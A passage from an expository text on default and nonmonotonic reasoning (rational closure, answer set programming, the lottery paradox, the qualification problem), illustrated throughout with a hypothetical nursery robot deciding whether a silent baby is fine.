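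The next rule, N ⇒ S, needs a baby who is silent and not breathing. That baby must be fine to satisfy S ⇒ F and not fine to satisfy N ⇒ ¬F, which is impossible, so the set does not tolerate N ⇒ S. The rule N ⇒ ¬F fails in the same way, because a baby who is not breathing must be silent, and a silent baby must be fine.

The robot gives S ⇒ F rank 0 and sets it aside. The other two rules tolerate each other, since a baby who is silent, not breathing and not fine breaks neither, so both get rank 1. With more rules, the robot would repeat the test on those left. If at some stage it could set none aside, the rules would be inconsistent. This would happen if the designer had written both S ⇒ F and S ⇒ ¬F. For n rules, the procedure takes at most n(n + 1)/2 tests.

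The robot then ranks the situations. A situation that breaks no rule has rank 0, and any other has a rank one higher than that of the highest-ranked rule it breaks.

| Situation | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| silent, breathing, fine | none | 0 |
| making noise, breathing, fine or not | none | 0 |
| silent, breathing, not fine | S ⇒ F | 1 |
| silent, not breathing, not fine | S ⇒ F | 1 |
| silent, not breathing, fine | N ⇒ ¬F | 2 |
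| making noise, not breathing, fine or not | N ⇒ S, and N ⇒ ¬F if fine | 2 |

Situations with lower ranks are more normal. The robot concludes whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked situations that fit its evidence. If it knows only S, the top row has the lowest rank, so it concludes that the baby is fine and breathing. If it knows S and N, the two rows that fit have ranks 1 and 2. The baby is not fine in the row with rank 1, so the robot concludes ¬F and can wake the parents.

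The same method settles the case of the breathing monitor, where default logic allowed an extension in which the robot disregarded the alert. Suppose we add the rule A ⇒ N, meaning that an alert normally indicates that the baby has stopped breathing. The original three rules don't tolerate this one, because a baby who is not breathing runs into the same conflict as before, so A ⇒ N gets rank 1. The robot now heeds the alert, because disregarding it would break a rule of rank 1, while heeding it breaks only S ⇒ F, which has rank 0. This result depends on N ⇒ S, which is so obvious that a designer might leave it out. Without it, every rule has rank 0, and the robot can't decide whether to heed the alert or infer from the silence that the baby is fine.

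Specificity doesn't help when neither class contains the other. Suppose feverish babies are normally not fine, and the baby is silent and feverish. Some silent babies have no fever and some feverish babies scream, so both rules have rank 0 and System Z yields no conclusion. Kraus and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which teenagers are normally poor and normally students, poor people are normally employed, and students normally aren't. Their system draws no conclusion about whether teenagers are employed, which they preferred to several extensions. That seems right for teenagers, but for the feverish baby the designer has to set a priority by hand, presumably by asking which mistake would be worse.

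### Red pyjamas

Suppose the camera shows that the silent baby is wearing red pyjamas. This shouldn't affect the robot's conclusion, and in default logic it doesn't, because the robot can still apply the silence default. But the extra fact causes difficulty for a set of rules that many logicians regard as the minimum for reasoning about what is normal.

Kraus and colleagues called this set System P, for "preferential". It has six rules:

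| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Silent babies are normally silent. |
| Left Logical Equivalence | "Silent and in the cot" has the same normal consequences as "in the cot and silent". |
| Right Weakening | If silent babies are normally asleep in the cot, they are normally in the cot. |
| And | If silent babies are normally fine and normally asleep, they are normally both. |
| Or | If silent babies and babbling babies are both normally fine, a baby who is one or the other is normally fine. |
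| Cautious Monotonicity | If silent babies are normally asleep and normally fine, silent babies who are asleep are normally fine. |

Cautious Monotonicity is a weaker form of the classical principle that adding information never removes a conclusion. Under it, the robot keeps its old conclusions when it learns a fact it already expected. For example, if we expect rain tonight and also expect a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow, we should expect Fireball to win even if it rains tonight. Default logic sometimes violates Cautious Monotonicity.

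System P needs no ranking to handle the case of the baby who isn't breathing. From N ⇒ S and N ⇒ ¬F, Cautious Monotonicity gives (N ∧ S) ⇒ ¬F in one step. It also follows that silent babies are normally breathing, because silent babies are normally fine and those who aren't breathing are normally not fine.

To infer that a silent baby in red pyjamas is fine, the robot would need (S ∧ Red) ⇒ F. Cautious Monotonicity would provide it if silent babies normally wore red pyjamas, but nobody has told the robot that they do. System P's other five rules don't help either. Suppose a family keeps the red pyjamas for nights when the baby is ill. Their baby is normally fine when silent, because it is normally well and in other pyjamas, but it normally isn't fine when silent in red pyjamas. All three of the robot's rules are still true. System P yields only conclusions that hold under every ordering of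 situations, from more to less normal, that satisfies the rules, so this family's ordering is enough to block the inference. Kraus and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their employment example. They thought a poor person with some property the rules never mention should still count as normally employed, but System P doesn't give this result.

They suggested a further principle, Rational Monotonicity, under which the robot may withdraw a conclusion only when it learns a fact it expected to be false. If it believes that silent babies are normally fine, it may withdraw that conclusion for a baby that has stopped breathing, because it expects silent babies to be breathing. It has no expectation either way about red pyjamas, so it should still conclude that silent babies in red pyjamas are normally fine.

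Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, argued that any reasonable method should obey this principle. But the principle alone doesn't determine whether the pyjamas matter, because it holds under any ranking of situations, including System Z's and one that fits the family with the special pyjamas. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the conclusions true under every such ranking are exactly those of System P, so the robot has to choose one ranking.

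*On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes their choice, called rational closure, as the ranking in which as many situations as possible are as plausible as the rules allow. System Z produces the same ranking. None of the rules mentions pyjamas, so each row of the earlier table splits into a row with red pyjamas and a row without, with the same rank. The most normal silent baby in red pyjamas has rank 0 and is fine. If the baby stops breathing, the robot concludes that it isn't fine, whatever it is wearing.

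Booth and Paris, in *A note on the rational closure of knowledge bases*, argue that rational closure is the simplest ranking that fits the rules, in the sense that it adds the least information. This is a good reason to prefer it to the ranking with the special pyjamas, which adds an unreported fact about one family. Lehmann and Magidor, more modestly, considered rational closure acceptable in many situations but doubted that any single method would suit them all.

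### The drowning problem

Rational closure has a well-known defect, which appears if we add the rule that silent babies are normally in the cot. This rule has rank 0, like S ⇒ F. If the robot learns that the baby has stopped breathing, it gives up the conclusion that the baby is fine, but it also stops assuming that the baby is in the cot.

The loss comes from the ranking. A silent baby who is not breathing and not fine already breaks S ⇒ F, which puts the situation at rank 1. Being out of the cot breaks a second rule, also of rank 0, so the situation stays at rank 1. Being in the cot is therefore no longer more normal than being out of it. Lehmann and Magidor acknowledged that an exceptional class doesn't inherit the general properties of the larger class. Logicians call this the drowning problem, because one exception submerges the other defaults at the same level.

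The effect also applies to facts that aren't about the baby. Suppose another rule of rank 0 is that the parents are normally in their bedroom at night. When the robot learns that the baby has stopped breathing, it loses this assumption too, at a time when it needs to know where to find them.

Whether the loss is harmful depends on the default. The rule that silent babies normally have nothing over their faces would drown too, which is useful because a blanket over the face could be why the baby stopped breathing, and the robot ought to check. Losing the default about where the parents are has no such benefit. For a safety monitor, losing defaults mostly errs on the side of caution, as long as raising the alarm doesn't depend on a default that drowns. The designer can keep important defaults by restating them for the emergency, for example that at night, when the baby is not breathing, the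 parents are normally in their bedroom. This rule has rank 1 and survives.

Lehmann later proposed a more general repair, lexicographic closure, which counts how many rules a situation breaks at each rank, starting with the highest. Breaking two rules of rank 0 is then worse than breaking one, so the robot still assumes that the baby is in the cot and the parents are in bed. It also still assumes that nothing is over the baby's face. *A reconstruction of multipreference closure* (2019) finds lexicographic closure too bold in some cases and develops a weaker variant.

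### Blue lips

Suppose instead that the camera shows a silent baby with blue lips, which can be a sign of too little oxygen. The robot has no rule about blue lips. Each row of the table again splits in two, and the most normal silent baby with blue lips has rank 0, so the robot concludes that the baby is fine and breathing.

Rational closure treats a fact as irrelevant if no rule connects it to anything. No rule mentions blue lips or red pyjamas, so it ignores the blue lips for the same reason it ignored the pyjamas.

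With System P, the robot would not conclude that the baby with blue lips was fine, but it would not conclude this about the baby in red pyjamas either, or about a baby under a striped blanket or in a room with the window open. A robot with a camera always knows details like these. If it had to take all its evidence into account, it would hardly ever conclude that a silent baby was fine, which is the same problem that the long classical rule had.

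A designer who thinks of blue lips can prevent the mistake with very little medical knowledge, by adding a rule that silent babies normally don't have blue lips. A silent baby with blue lips then breaks a rule of rank 0. The drowning problem is useful here, because S ⇒ F drowns and the robot no longer concludes that the baby is fine. This is only a weak exception, since the robot doesn't conclude that anything is wrong. Under lexicographic closure, the robot would conclude "fine" again, because a silent baby with blue lips breaks one rule if it is fine and two if it is unwell.

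Another way to write the weak exception is to deny a rule. Booth and Paris extended rational closure to cover statements such as "it is not the case that silent babies with blue lips are normally fine". Under Rational Monotonicity, a robot that accepts that silent babies are normally fine, but denies this of those with blue lips, must also expect silent babies not to have blue lips. That expectation is reasonable here, but a designer might want the robot to treat a sign with caution without assuming anything about how common it is. Booth and Varzinczak (2021) note that not everyone accepts Rational Monotonicity and that some researchers favour a weaker requirement, which Kraus and colleagues called Disjunctive Rationality. It would allow the robot not to conclude that silent babies with blue lips are fine, without predicting whether silent babies have blue lips, provided it still concluded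 that those without blue lips are fine.

All of these remedies require somebody to think of blue lips beforehand.

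## Missing readings and the cost of a wrong guess

If a breathing monitor slips off the baby's foot, the robot no longer knows whether the baby is breathing. With the guarded default, or with the sentence ¬Breathing → Ab, it still concludes that a silent baby is fine. Only the information that the baby is not breathing would block this conclusion, and the detached monitor can't supply it.

A more careful robot needs a rule that separates "known not to be breathing" from "not known to be breathing". Answer set programming can express both. *Answer Set Programming*, a textbook by Vladimir Lifschitz, dates the method to the turn of the century. The programmer describes a problem, and a program called a solver finds the solutions. *Answer Set Programming A Primer* (2009) gives the example of a Sudoku, where the programmer specifies what makes a grid correct, not how to fill one in. Each solution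 is an answer set, a set of statements that are true under the program.

### Two kinds of "not"

An answer set program has two negations. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) explains that "not p" holds if the program fails to prove p, whereas ¬p holds only if a fact or a rule establishes that p is false. According to lecture slides from TU Dresden, ¬p is true if ¬p is in the answer set, and "not p" is true if p is missing from it.

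If a working monitor detects breath, it gives the robot the fact breathing. If it detects that breath has stopped, it gives the robot ¬breathing. A monitor on the mattress gives the robot neither fact, so ¬breathing is not true, but "not breathing" is, because it requires only that the robot lack the fact breathing.

In the notation of these programs, ← means "if" and a comma means "and". The baby rule becomes

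fine ← silent, not ab, not ¬fine

The designer can now choose between two rules for ab. The trusting version is

ab ← ¬breathing

and the cautious version is

ab ← not breathing

| Monitor | Trusting version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| detects breath | fine | fine |
| detects no breath | no conclusion | no conclusion |
| sends no reading | fine | no conclusion |

In the bottom row, the robot knows only that the baby is silent. A solver accepts a candidate set as an answer set if the rules produce exactly that set when every "not" is checked against the candidate. Under the trusting version, {silent, fine} passes. It contains neither ab nor ¬fine, so the baby rule produces fine, and nothing produces ab. Under the cautious version, {silent, fine} fails because it lacks breathing, so the rules also produce ab. The set {silent, ab} passes, and it contains neither fine nor ¬fine.

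The cautious version is an instance of what logicians call the cancellation axiom. Michael Gelfond and Yulia Kahl teach it as part of a general method for writing defaults in *Knowledge Representation, Reasoning, and the Design of Intelligent Agents* (2014). If e is an exception to a default, the axiom is

ab ← not ¬e

It blocks the default unless something shows that the case is not an exception. In the nursery the exception is ¬breathing, so the robot can apply the default only if something shows that the baby is breathing.

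Kahl gives an example in which parents normally care about their children, but the inhabitants of a mythical country don't. Jim's mother, Kathy, was born in Moldova, so the program concludes that she cares about him. Nobody has recorded where Jim's father, Pit, was born, so the cancellation axiom keeps the program from drawing any conclusion about him. Without that axiom, the program would conclude that Pit cares about Jim, just as the trusting robot concludes that an unmonitored baby is fine.

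Kahl also explains that the trusting version, ab ← e, is enough when the program has complete information about who the exceptions are. It would therefore suit a monitor that always reported a baby who had stopped breathing.

Answer set programming has a further advantage for the nursery, which is that its rules run in one direction only. In default logic, the strong exception ¬Breathing → ¬Fine also meant Fine → Breathing. This let the robot infer breathing from silence and then disregard an alert. Written as a program, the strong exception and the rule about alerts are

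¬fine ← ¬breathing

¬breathing ← alert, not breathing

Suppose the baby is silent and an alert arrives. A solver never uses the strong exception backwards, so no rule derives breathing. The solver derives ¬breathing from the alert, and ¬fine from ¬breathing. There is only one answer set, and the robot wakes the parents without needing priorities between rules.

The designer has to decide which assumptions the robot should confirm and which it may take for granted. The cancellation axiom ab ← not ¬overheated requires the robot to establish that the baby isn't too hot before it can conclude that the baby is fine. A similar axiom for blankets requires it to establish that nothing is over the baby's face. Writing such an axiom for every exception would bring back the conditions that made the long classical rule unusable, and a robot with only a microphone could never satisfy them.

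### A dead microphone

The same choice arises for the fact that the baby is silent. A designer might write

silent ← not sound

This is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not known to be true as false. It is safe here while the microphone works, because a working microphone would pick up a cry. If the microphone fails, or every sensor is unplugged, the program has no report of sound, so it derives silent. With the trusting version of the baby rule, it then derives fine, although the baby may be screaming.

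The cautious version doesn't help if the breathing monitor is still working, because a screaming baby is breathing. The designer has to fix the rule about sound instead. The designer can have the microphone send a noise reading every few seconds, and let the robot infer that the baby is silent only from a low reading. A dead microphone sends no readings, so the robot can't make that inference.

For breathing, the closed-world assumption leads to the opposite mistake. With

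¬breathing ← not breathing

and the strong exception, the robot concludes that the baby is not fine each time the monitor loses its signal. It never overlooks a baby who has stopped breathing merely because the signal is gone, but it wakes the parents for every loose strap.

The assumption is more reliable when somebody has chosen what to report. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a program that chooses holidays. Whoever enters a resort into the database would mention a beach next to it, so if the entry doesn't mention one, the program can infer that there isn't one. Basu (2019) adopts the assumption in *Conversational AI* for answering questions about written passages. With a microphone, nobody chooses what to report, and a cry may go unreported because the battery is flat.

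### When to go and look

Whether the robot should act on a missing reading depends on how likely an emergency is and how much harm missing one would do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a silent baby has stopped breathing in 1 check in 10 million. The robot has a simple breathing sensor whose signal stops if the baby stops breathing, but also drops out in 1 check in 100 when the baby is breathing normally. Going to look carries a penalty of one unit for effort and disturbance, and missing an emergency carries a penalty of a million units.

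In 10 million checks of a silent baby, the robot should expect one baby who has stopped breathing and about 100,000 signal dropouts. When it loses the signal, the chance that the baby has stopped breathing is therefore about 1 in 100,000.

| Evidence | Chance that the baby has stopped breathing | Expected cost of not looking | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, with no breathing sensor fitted | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 |
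| Silence and a lost signal | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 1 |

The expected cost of not looking is the chance of an emergency multiplied by a million, the cost of missing one. If the robot has only silence to go on, that is less than the cost of looking, so it can stay put. If the signal has been lost, it is ten times the cost of looking, so the robot should look, even though it will almost certainly find a sleeping baby.

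This answer relies on the signal stopping when the breathing does. If the sensor has a separate message for "no breath" and loses its signal only because of flat batteries, a lost signal is no evidence about the baby. The chance of an emergency stays at 1 in 10 million, and on these numbers the robot needn't look. If only some stoppages cause a lost signal and the sensor reports the others, looking is worthwhile when more than about 1 stoppage in 10 causes a lost signal. A designer needs to know how the sensor fails to choose between the trusting and cautious versions.

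If waking a parent does 20 units of harm, a lost signal doesn't justify it, because the expected harm of doing nothing is only 10. The robot should first go and look at the baby, then wake somebody if it sees that the baby isn't breathing. With one check a minute for ten hours, it would make about six such trips a night. Parents who had to make those trips themselves would probably switch the robot off within a week.

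A high probability isn't enough by itself to justify a default, because the level required depends on what happens if the robot is wrong. In this example, the robot may assume that the baby is breathing only if the chance that it has stopped is below 1 in a million, so being 99.999% sure falls short. If missing an emergency were only a thousand times as bad as having to look, 99.999% would be ample.

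Chan (1992), in *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox*, works out a similar choice for a keeper who must decide whether to open an eagle's cage. A sick eagle will die if the cage stays shut, and a healthy one will escape if he opens it. Let p be the probability that the eagle is sick and u the value of its health, with the value of keeping it in the zoo set at 1. Keeping the cage shut is better by

(1 − p) − pu

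If there is a 10% chance that the eagle is sick, the two choices are equally good when u is 9. If u is higher, as it might be for an endangered species, the keeper should open the cage even though the eagle is probably well.

Chan concluded that people make some default assumptions because they are probable and others because assuming the opposite would be too risky. He thought that the second kind was common in practice and that the logics of the time didn't account for it. Drivers wear seat belts even when they expect to arrive safely, and the belt doesn't interfere with the journey. Similarly, a robot that looks through a camera can prepare for an emergency without disturbing a sleeping baby, but if it has to switch on the light, it could wake the baby.

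In either case, the robot can look at the baby without believing that it has stopped breathing, just as McCarthy's passenger takes the bridge because a train might be coming.

### McCarthy's robot

A robot needs some source for the harm it assigns to each wrong guess, and small changes in those values can reverse its decision. Such a reversal is the turning point of McCarthy's short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2004). In the story, the law forbids household robots to lead children to think of them as people. A robot called R781 works for a mother who neglects her son Travis, and it calculates that he will die unless he believes that somebody loves him. When R781 tells her this, she orders it to love the baby.

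R781 can only pretend to love Travis. It values his death at −0.883 and his believing that a robot is a person at −0.900, so on these two numbers alone it would obey its standing rule against imitating a human and let him die. The mother's order raises the value of pretending, which makes the value of saving Travis higher by 0.002. R781 puts on a doll's face, imitates a mother's voice and gets him to drink. The company responsible for the robots later warns that once R781 calculates that Travis would survive without the pretense, even barely, it will follow the rule again and drop him. A committee also finds that adding 0.05 to the penalty for imitating a human would have prevented the rescue.

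The nursery example has a similar weakness. If the designer had judged missing an emergency to be 50,000 times as bad as looking, rather than a million times, the expected loss from ignoring a lost signal would be half a unit and the robot would stay put. It is hard to say what evidence would show which figure is right.

### The lottery paradox

Another difficulty, known as the lottery paradox, appears when a robot accepts every sufficiently probable statement and then combines them. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. A robot that accepts any statement at least 99.9% likely to be true will accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through all 1,000. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one will.

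Suppose nursery robots lose the signals from a million babies, each of whom is 99.999% likely to be breathing on the invented numbers. If the robots accept anything this probable by default, they will conclude in every case that the baby is breathing. Together, these conclusions imply that none of the million babies has stopped breathing. But about ten probably have, and the chance that none has is roughly 1 in 22,000.

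The trouble comes from the And rule of System P, which lets the robot join two normal consequences into one. This is usually harmless for two statements, but a little probability can be lost each time the robot uses the rule, and after enough steps the combined conclusion may be almost certainly false. Lehner (1989), in *Inference Policies*, notes that most logics with retractable conclusions face some form of the lottery paradox, and considers this a serious defect in them as theories of inference.

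Chan took the paradox in his title from Donald Perlis. It replaces the tickets with eagles. A zoo keeper called Bob has ten eagles recorded as healthy. A laboratory tells him that some of them are sick and can't fly, but it has mixed up the blood samples. Bob keeps every cage shut, as if each eagle could fly, but he worries that the vet is late. Perlis took this to show that commonsense beliefs are inconsistent.

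Chan replied that Bob's behaviour doesn't reveal what he believes. If a shut cage does a sick eagle no harm, Bob should keep the cage shut unless he is certain the eagle is sick. He can do so while believing only that each eagle is probably healthy, which is consistent with believing that at least one is sick. The reply seems right, but it means Bob can no longer conclude outright that "this eagle can fly", which is the sort of conclusion defaults are meant to provide.

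A program that reasons credulously with default logic would pick one eagle as the sick one and conclude that the other nine can fly. Chan calculated that if exactly one eagle is sick and each is equally likely to be, an average of 8.2 of the ten conclusions will be correct. All ten are correct if the program picks the right eagle, which happens one time in ten, and eight are correct otherwise. He thought this a good result when errors do little harm, because the program gains many useful conclusions and can try another choice later.

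In a hospital ward with ten babies, an alarm indicates that one has stopped breathing, but not which. A credulous robot that picks a cot at random will also be right about 8.2 of the ten babies on average. But nine times out of ten, it goes to the wrong cot and believes that the baby in danger is fine. Counting correct conclusions is a poor measure when one of them matters far more than the rest.

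Raising the standard of proof doesn't necessarily make a robot safer. Lehner discusses reasoning in which someone concludes that a thing is true because they would know if it were false. The robot might conclude that the baby is breathing because it would know if the baby had stopped. Suppose that "knowing" means being at least 90% sure. A robot that is 95% sure the baby has stopped then knows it, and raises the alarm. If the designer demands 99% certainty to make the robot more careful, 95% no longer counts as knowing. The robot then doesn't know that the baby has stopped, so it concludes with 99% confidence that the baby is breathing.

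### Where defaults are safe

Lehner argued that designers should choose a method of inference that suits the kind of problem the robot will face, and that careful reasoning about probabilities may lead them to choose a method that doesn't use probabilities. He didn't conclude that they should abandon defaults. A designer can do the calculation about lost signals once, in advance, and give the robot a simple rule about when to look.

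He described three conditions under which defaults are sensible. First, somebody has designed the cues to support correct conclusions, particularly where a false one could do harm. Second, an agent that acts on a false conclusion finds out that it was false. Third, it finds out early enough to reverse its decision before the damage is serious.

Much housework meets these conditions. The robot can assume that the clean bottles are in the usual cupboard, because the family puts them there to make them easy to find. If the cupboard is empty, the robot will find out when it opens the door and can look elsewhere. A program that answers questions about a passage can also guess fairly safely. Basu reports that a system called CASPR, which combined defaults with general knowledge, answered 135 of 171 questions about Wikipedia passages correctly. The other 36 answers would matter little to a reader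 who could check the passage, but an error rate of 21% would be intolerable in a nursery.

The case of the silent baby meets none of the conditions. Nobody designed silence as a sign that a baby is well. If the robot wrongly concludes that the baby is fine, the silence continues, and the robot may not discover its mistake until it is too late to help.

Designers can change some of this by adding equipment. A monitor that sends a signal for each breath provides a cue designed for the purpose. If the robot goes to look whenever the signals stop, it gets feedback soon after its assumption fails. This makes the default much less dangerous, although the rule and the baby haven't changed.

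### Listening for breath

Real infant monitors infer breathing from various measurements, each of which relies on different assumptions. *Application of Autoencoder-Assisted Recurrent Neural Networks to Prevent Cases of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (Du, 2019) surveys several kinds. Most audio monitors simply relay sound and leave the parents to interpret it. Oximeters react slowly because they measure blood oxygen, which can stay at a tolerable level for some time after breathing has stopped. Clip-on devices detect movement with an accelerometer, and presumably might also register somebody rocking the cot.

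Du, then a high school student in New York State, built a prototype that listens for breaths. A 15-centimetre dish concentrates the sound on a microphone, and a neural network labels short stretches of it as an inhalation, an exhalation or unknown. The program also measures the time between breaths and raises an alert if the current gap is unusually long for that sleeper or if the gaps are steadily getting longer.

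A microphone that can hear breathing reverses the rule about the silent baby, because complete silence is then the sign of an emergency. With an ordinary microphone, which can't hear breathing, a parent expects silence from a sleeping child. The prototype uses a closed-world assumption, so when it doesn't detect a breath, it infers that the baby has not taken one.

In Du's tests, the system picked out 92.5% of breaths from background noise and never mistook noise for a breath. The second result matters more for safety, because noise counted as a breath could hide the fact that breathing had stopped. When Du simulated a complete stop, the alert came after about 11 seconds on average. A gradual slowing took about 53 seconds to detect.

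None of the recordings came from infants. Du used other people's breathing and public sound collections, and acknowledged that the system would need tests on real infants. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would protect a baby, and no evidence of how accurate the monitors that parents can buy are. Du also did not report a rate of false alerts.

A missing reading can arise easily. The early versions of the network did very well on the prepared test clips, but slight changes in background noise made them label breathing as "unknown" with more than 99% confidence. Du made the final version more reliable by training it on recordings with added noise, but its accuracy with some other microphones was still only just above 81%.

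Missing 7.5% of breaths would be a nuisance over a whole night. Suppose a baby takes 30 breaths a minute for ten hours, and the monitor's misses are independent of each other. The monitor would miss three breaths in a row about seven or eight times a night, but five in a row only about once in three weeks. Waiting for five missed breaths would therefore prevent most false alerts, but it would also delay the alert in a real emergency by ten seconds. Noise that hides one breath will probably hide the next as well, so the true number of false alerts would be higher.

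## Assumptions about actions and the passage of time

A check shows only how things were when it was made. The standard example is a potato in a car's tailpipe, which would stop the engine from starting, yet drivers turn the key without looking for one. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), points out that looking would not settle the matter, because somebody could push a potato into the pipe while the driver walks to the door and gets in. A driver who wanted to be certain would have to get out and look again each time, and so could never start the car.

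Thielscher concludes that the absence of a potato in the tailpipe should not be an ordinary precondition, which a robot must prove before it can plan to start the car. The robot should assume the pipe is clear until something suggests otherwise, and change its plan if it sees a potato. It should likewise assume that the baby is breathing. Looking into the cot doesn't remove the need for this assumption, because the robot relies on it again as soon as it sees the chest rise and turns away.

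The rules for the silent baby apply to a single moment. A robot that plans its actions or remembers what it saw an hour ago also needs rules that connect one moment to another. These rules cause problems for the method of assuming as few abnormalities as possible.

### Which actions are possible

The usual notation for such rules is the situation calculus, which McCarthy introduced in 1963. A situation is a stretch of time in which no fact changes. The robot starts in situation S0, and each action leads to a new situation. Fluents are facts that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether the baby is in the cot. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s.

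Thielscher's example is a robot that moves toy blocks. Ideally, it can pick up a block and put it on another whenever nothing is on top of either. A real robot may fail even then, because the block is stuck, the gripper has jammed or the battery is low. If the rule for Poss mentions only the ideal conditions, a single such failure contradicts it. Thielscher therefore adds two conditions to the rule: nothing abnormal stops the block from being moved, and nothing abnormal affects the gripper. The robot can assume both by circumscription. If it learns that somebody has glued the block to the table, it infers that the block can't be moved and no longer expects to succeed.

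Some authors use "qualification problem" in a narrower sense. If the robot knows that the cot can hold only one baby, it can infer that it can't lay one twin there while the other is in it, even if nobody has listed this among the conditions for laying a baby down. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter used the name in 1994 for the problem of deriving such preconditions from known constraints. Thielscher objects that these are ordinary preconditions, which the robot must prove, whereas McCarthy meant conditions that it may assume. A solution to the narrower problem wouldn't help with the potato, because nothing the robot knows implies that the pipe is clear.

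### The robot with the glue

In 1987 Vladimir Lifschitz found that circumscription goes wrong when one action normally causes an abnormality that blocks another. In Thielscher's example, the robot can glue a block to the table if the block can be moved, the gripper works and the glue is usable. Once glued, the block can't be moved.

Suppose block A is on the table, blocks A and B have nothing on top of them, and there is no sign of trouble. We would expect that the robot can move A onto B, that it can instead glue A to the table, and that it cannot move A after gluing it. Minimizing abnormality supports none of these three predictions.

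To see why, count the abnormalities. If the gluing works, block A is abnormal afterwards, because it can't be moved. That makes one. Now suppose that the gluing fails because, for no reason at all, block A could not be moved in the first place. The robot never glues it down, so nothing need be abnormal afterwards. That makes one as well. A broken gripper or useless glue would have the same result:

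| What happens | Abnormal at the start | Abnormal after the attempt to glue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gluing works | nothing | block A | 1 |
| The gluing fails because of the block | block A | nothing | 1 |
| The gluing fails because of the gripper | the gripper | nothing | 1 |
| The gluing fails because of the glue | the glue | nothing | 1 |

The total can't be zero, because if nothing were abnormal at the start, the gluing would work and produce an abnormality. All four rows are therefore minimal, and the robot may conclude only what is true in all of them. Logicians call the last three anomalous models. As Thielscher notes, no action is possible in all the minimal models, so the robot can't plan to do anything.

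A nursery robot could have the same trouble with a plug. Suppose it unplugs the breathing monitor to make room for a bottle warmer. An unplugged monitor is abnormal, but the robot can avoid that abnormality by supposing that the plug was jammed in the socket, which is also one abnormality. The robot therefore can't conclude that the monitor is off, even though it has just unplugged it.

The better-known version of this problem is the Yale shooting problem, which Hanks and McDermott published in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), a year before Lifschitz's paper. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The logic treats it as abnormal for a fact to stop being true, because facts normally persist. In the story we expect, the gun stays loaded and the person dies, so the only abnormality is that the person stops being alive. In a rival story,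 the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. That also takes one abnormality, so the logic can't choose between the two stories. Hanks and McDermott showed that default logic has the same difficulty and concluded that such logics inherently cannot represent this kind of reasoning. That was too pessimistic, since by 2001 Thielscher could point to several satisfactory solutions for persistence, though the qualification problem had received much less attention.

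### Abnormalities that have a cause

In each of the unwanted stories, something goes wrong without a cause. A block won't move because it is glued down, but nothing causes the gripper to break just before the robot uses the glue. Counting abnormalities doesn't distinguish failures that have a cause from failures that don't.

One way to account for the passage of time is to prioritize avoiding early abnormalities over late ones, because causes come before their effects. Yoav Shoham developed this idea in the 1980s. A robot using it would sooner assume a stuck block later than a jammed gripper at the start, so it expects the gluing to work. But Thielscher reports that the method is reliable only if the robot has complete information and its actions have definite outcomes. For example, suppose the robot detects a breath at midnight and finds at one o'clock that the baby is not breathing. If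 it prefers late abnormalities, it will conclude that the breathing stopped just before one, even though it has no evidence about the time and the answer could affect what a doctor does.

Thielscher's own repair treats abnormality as a fluent, a fact that actions can change, and records its cause. When the robot glues down block A, it also makes A impossible to move, with the glue recorded as the cause. The robot uses default rules to assume that nothing was abnormal at the start and that no outside cause has made anything abnormal since. It does not try to minimize the abnormality caused by the glue. In the example, the two assumptions can both be true throughout, so the gluing works, the block sticks, and all three predictions follow. Thielscher proves that the default theory has exactly one extension here, so it allows no other account of what happens.

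Recording the cause is also useful when a problem ends. If somebody dissolves the glue, the abnormality due to glue disappears, but the block remains immovable if there is a second reason. Abnormalities persist unless something ends them. A robot that glues down a block, works on other blocks and comes back to the first should infer that it is still stuck. The robot that unplugged the monitor at ten in the evening still concludes at four in the morning that it is off, unless it learns that somebody has plugged it in again.

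The repair also handles actions that might cause trouble. In Thielscher's example, a robot exposes the glue to air, which may or may not dry it out. The robot can't then assume that the glue is still usable, because drying would have a cause and the defaults exclude only uncaused abnormalities. Similarly, a robot that lays a loose blanket over the baby can no longer assume that the baby's face is uncovered, as it could if it had left the blanket in the cupboard. However, the designer must have listed the blanket slipping as a possible effect, because the logic can't supply it.

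Thielscher acknowledges that the repair doesn't make the reasoning fast. To check that a default is consistent with the robot's other beliefs, an ordinary theorem prover must rule out every listed obstacle, which is close to the checking that defaults were supposed to avoid. He suggests that a solution would need a different kind of computation, probably a parallel one, that considers an obstacle only when some information makes it relevant. Still, the method was practical enough for Thielscher and a colleague to build it into a programming language and use it for high-level robot control.

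### Ways for an action to fail

Suppose the nursery robot reaches for a button that rings a bell beside the parents' bed. If a chair blocks its arm, it can't press the button. Thielscher calls this a strong qualification, meaning an abnormality that makes an action impossible. If the robot presses the button but the bell's battery is flat, the abnormality is a weak qualification, because the action happens without its usual effect.

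A strong qualification belongs in the rule that specifies when an action is possible, and a weak one in the rule that specifies what the action does. The difference matters because a weakly qualified action may still change something. In Thielscher's example, a robot lifts a slippery block, which falls before it reaches its destination. The block is no longer where it was and is not where the robot meant to put it, so the robot should conclude that it is somewhere on the table.

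A dead microphone is a weak qualification of listening, because the robot can still carry out the action but doesn't learn whether the baby is making a noise.

Both kinds of qualification normally last, but an accident, in Thielscher's sense, is a failure that doesn't normally happen again, such as the robot's finger slipping off the button. He has the robot assume that one accident is more likely than a lasting fault, but that a lasting fault is more likely than two accidents in a row. So after one failure with the bell, the robot would press the button again, and after a second it would conclude that something is wrong with the bell and go to the bedroom.

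Existing versions of default logic with priorities ranked defaults one at a time, so they could not express that a fault is less believable than one accident but more believable than two. Thielscher ranked sets of defaults instead. His order is reasonable for toy blocks, but it may not suit every action. For a button that summons help, a designer might prefer the robot to suspect a fault after the first failure and go straight to the bedroom.

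### Separate assumptions for separate effects

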